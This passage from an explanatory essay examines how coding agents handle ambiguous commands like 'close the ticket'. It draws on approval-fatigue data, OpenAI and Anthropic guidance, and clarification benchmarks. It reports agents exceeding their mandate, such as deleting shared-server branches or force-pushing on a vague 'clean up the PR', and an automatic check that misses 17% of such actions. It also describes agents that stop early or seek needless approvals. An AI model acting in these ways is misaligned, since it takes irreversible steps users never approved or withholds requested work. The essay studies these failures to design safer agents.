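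The readings of other commands share far fewer steps. Launching a database and creating one share little beyond checking what exists. Both readings of "close the ticket" end with the ticket closed, but closing it now is not a shared step, because if the developer wants a repair, the ticket should stay open until the repair works. The only steps that fit both readings are reading the ticket and perhaps trying to reproduce the fault.

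An agent could also satisfy several readings of a command at once. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to cover all the possibilities, if possible, when a request is ambiguous. An agent told to "open the pull request" can create it and reply with a link, which also serves a user who wanted to see it. This is safe only if the extra operation is harmless. If "finish the script" could mean writing it or running it, an agent that does both may run something the user wanted to review first.

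The rule above supports each policy under different conditions. An agent should act when mistakes would do little harm and it reports clearly what it did. It should ask when a mistake can't be undone and there is little evidence of what the user meant. While it waits for an answer, it can do the steps that the possible meanings share.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and warns of approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

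Stronger evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

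Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, and developers are probably more careful with their own projects. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts.

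Permission prompts are probably even less useful for catching a wrong operation. The testers missed obviously dangerous commands, whereas `gh issue close 10` looks like exactly what the developer asked for. The automatic check may not help either, because Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and closing a GitHub issue too early is none of these.

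Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan contains more to disagree with, which may account for much of the gap. But a plan such as "fix the discount codes, then close ticket 10" also shows how the agent has interpreted the command, which a permission prompt for the first file change doesn't. Reading one plan may also be less tiring than reading 50 prompts.

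This evidence is a reason to ask less often. If each question makes the user less likely to read the next, asking does more harm than the five minutes lost in the example. An agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that as models take more consequential actions, it wants them to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend, while remaining faithful to that intent and to human oversight.

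In a passage of the revised text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The first would mark ticket 10 as closed while customers still couldn't use their codes. The second might rewrite the checkout because it assumes the shop wants working discounts. OpenAI says the model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as a decision the user has already made. For ticket 10, that supports telling the developer that there is no repair and letting them choose what to do.

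Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists conversations and memories among the things a model should use to understand what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't overgeneralize from such evidence or let it override the details of a request. So if a developer has always used "close" to mean changing a ticket's status, an agent can reasonably assume the same meaning today, unless the message is "close ticket 10 by fixing the codes".

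In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model acting as an agent to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when the user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant was to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and ask where appropriate. This is close to the rule above, but without the numbers.

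The 2026 revision also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level, where neither developers nor users can override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. A user who says "close all 300 tickets, I don't care who gets an email" therefore has more control over side effects than before, but a vague "close the tickets" doesn't set the principle aside.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Anthropic's guidance on coding agents is more specific about commands. One example of what its automatic check should block is an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the shared server. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The check should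 also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

The check still makes mistakes when the user's verb is vague. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. Cleaning up a PR might include a force-push, but the user never mentioned one.

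Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers who build on one of its newest models, describes agents that stop too early and agents that ask for approvals they don't need. On long tasks, the model sometimes stops with a list of what remains or an offer to continue. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests an instruction that begins "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for". This is sensible when the work is clear. With "close the ticket", however, the agent doesn't know whether the user also wants the repair done, and such an instruction might push it to assume so.

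Neither company gives a threshold for asking, but both say the decision depends mainly on how clear the request is and how much harm a wrong guess could do.

### Does asking help?

Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how much agents gain from asking. Nearly all remove requirements from a programming task, so their results apply only partly to an ambiguous operation.

The gains can be very large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request for new software and could question a simulated client, which was another language model with the complete requirements. Then it had to build the software without further help. The researchers compared three conditions for two of their nine models:

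| Model | No questions | Questions allowed | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Each percentage is the share of tasks in which the software passed every test. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, reached 67% when it could ask questions.

Asking questions recovered only part of the missing information, and agents didn't always understand the answers. After the conversation, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.4% of its answers were wrong even though the client had fully explained the requirement. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test with 480 projects, the main difficulty was also remembering the answers and turning them into working software, rather than asking questions.

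More questions are not always better. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to do nothing but ask questions about incomplete bug reports. They rewarded it for four things: not asking what the report already contained, not using generic questions, asking what the user could answer, and asking for information that tends to help. A separate agent then attempted the repair, using answers drawn from the complete report. On 250 reports, the results were:

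| Source of questions | Average number of questions | Repairs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well, with CLARITI ahead by three reports out of 250, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. For one report, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked none.

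Even so, the complete reports contained answers to only about 37% of either model's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to ask for something the user can see or do, such as sharing an error message or giving a version number. Users usually can't answer questions like "What is the optimal version?" When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerability, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. They suspect that useless exchanges distract the repair agent.

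*ClarEval* comes closest to testing ambiguous verbs. It includes three unclear versions of each of 750 programming problems: one omits the goal, one omits some technical conditions, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. When GPT-4o, now an old model, had to write code without asking questions, its success rate was 89% on the clear problems and 9% on the unclear ones. Its rate was lowest with vague terms, at 6.7%, and was 9.8% with missing goals and 10.4% with missing conditions.

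*ClarEval* concludes that vague terms are the hardest kind of ambiguity, but these figures are weak support. They match 11, 16 and 17 successes out of 164, the number of problems in one of the two collections that *ClarEval* draws on. If that is how they were calculated, the whole difference comes from five or six problems. The paper's other measures, such as how many turns agents needed, mostly support the same conclusion.

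*ClarEval* also compares how 11 agents ask for missing details. GPT5-Coder usually put all its questions in one message and had the details it needed after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns because it asked about one detail, waited for the answer and only then identified the next one it needed.

### From missing requirements to ambiguous operations

Some of these lessons should carry over. Any user can say whether they want the agent to fix the bug or just close the ticket, since answering doesn't require knowing how the software works. If the agent is also unsure which ticket the user means, it should ask both questions in one message. It should also ask before starting a long task. In the first quarter of the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, clients revealed an average of 69% of the requirements missing from their first request. Li, Wang and colleagues note that clients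 may be hard to reach later.

The size of the gains probably doesn't carry over. An agent choosing between two readings of "close the ticket" will often guess right, whereas it has no way to guess a client's refund policy. A question about the operation therefore prevents fewer failures on average, but it also takes much less effort to answer, because one short reply is enough. Vijayvargiya and colleagues explicitly distinguish their subject from ambiguities that involve a single uncertainty about what the user means, such as the one in "close the ticket".

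The benchmarks also don't test whether agents notice on their own that they need to ask, which may be where they are weakest. SWE-Clar's instructions required agents to clarify important details, *ClarEval*'s encouraged them to ask, and CLARITI was built only to ask questions. An agent at work gets no such hint that "close" has a second reading. Without instructions to ask, the models in UnderSpecBench differed greatly in how often they did.

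Finally, a wrong guess in these tests produces failing code but doesn't destroy any data. The benchmarks can therefore measure whether asking questions leads to better software, but not whether an agent follows the rule by asking more readily when a mistake would be permanent.

### Clearer commands and clearer tools

Users can avoid much of this by describing the end state they want:

| Instead of | One possible meaning | Another possible meaning |
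|---|---|---|
| "Close the ticket" | "Mark ticket 10 as closed. The repair is already live." | "Get discount codes working at the checkout, then close ticket 10." |
| "Start the database" | "Bring the shop's database back online with its existing data." | "Set up a new, empty database for the sales report." |
| "Finish the migration" | "Copy the remaining prices, and keep both columns." | "Switch the site to `price_cents`, check it, and then remove `price`." |
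| "Open the pull request" | "Create a pull request from this branch." | "Show me the pull request for this branch." |

A developer who has only one reading of "close the ticket" in mind can still say what should be true afterwards. The agent can also check its work against that description.

A user who gives an agent an end state should describe what must be true in the world, not just in the record. An agent can achieve "I want no open tickets about discount codes" by closing them all without fixing the codes. Closing the tickets would not achieve "Customers can use their codes". Before a long task, it also helps to say what the agent should do if the facts differ from what the user expects, as in "if nobody has merged a repair, leave the ticket open and tell me".

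Tool designers can give each operation its own name. If a tool is called `close_ticket`, an agent told to "close the ticket" may take the matching name as evidence that it has found the right operation. `mark_ticket_closed` is clearer, especially if the description adds that the tool changes only the status. Likewise, `create_pull_request` and `show_pull_request` are better than a single `open_pull_request` that behaves differently depending on its inputs. Nobody seems to have tested how much such names help with ambiguous commands, but they take almost no effort to use in a new tool.

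A tool's reply can be equally specific. "Status changed to closed; customer notified" is more useful than "Success", because the agent is likely to pass it on to the user. Confirmation prompts should also describe effects, because a developer is more likely to stop at "This will email the customer and lock the ticket" than at a line of code.

Designers can also make mistakes less serious. In the bookshop example, a delay like Zendesk's between "Solved" and "Closed" would turn a 120-minute mistake into one closer to 10 minutes, so the agent could close more tickets without asking.
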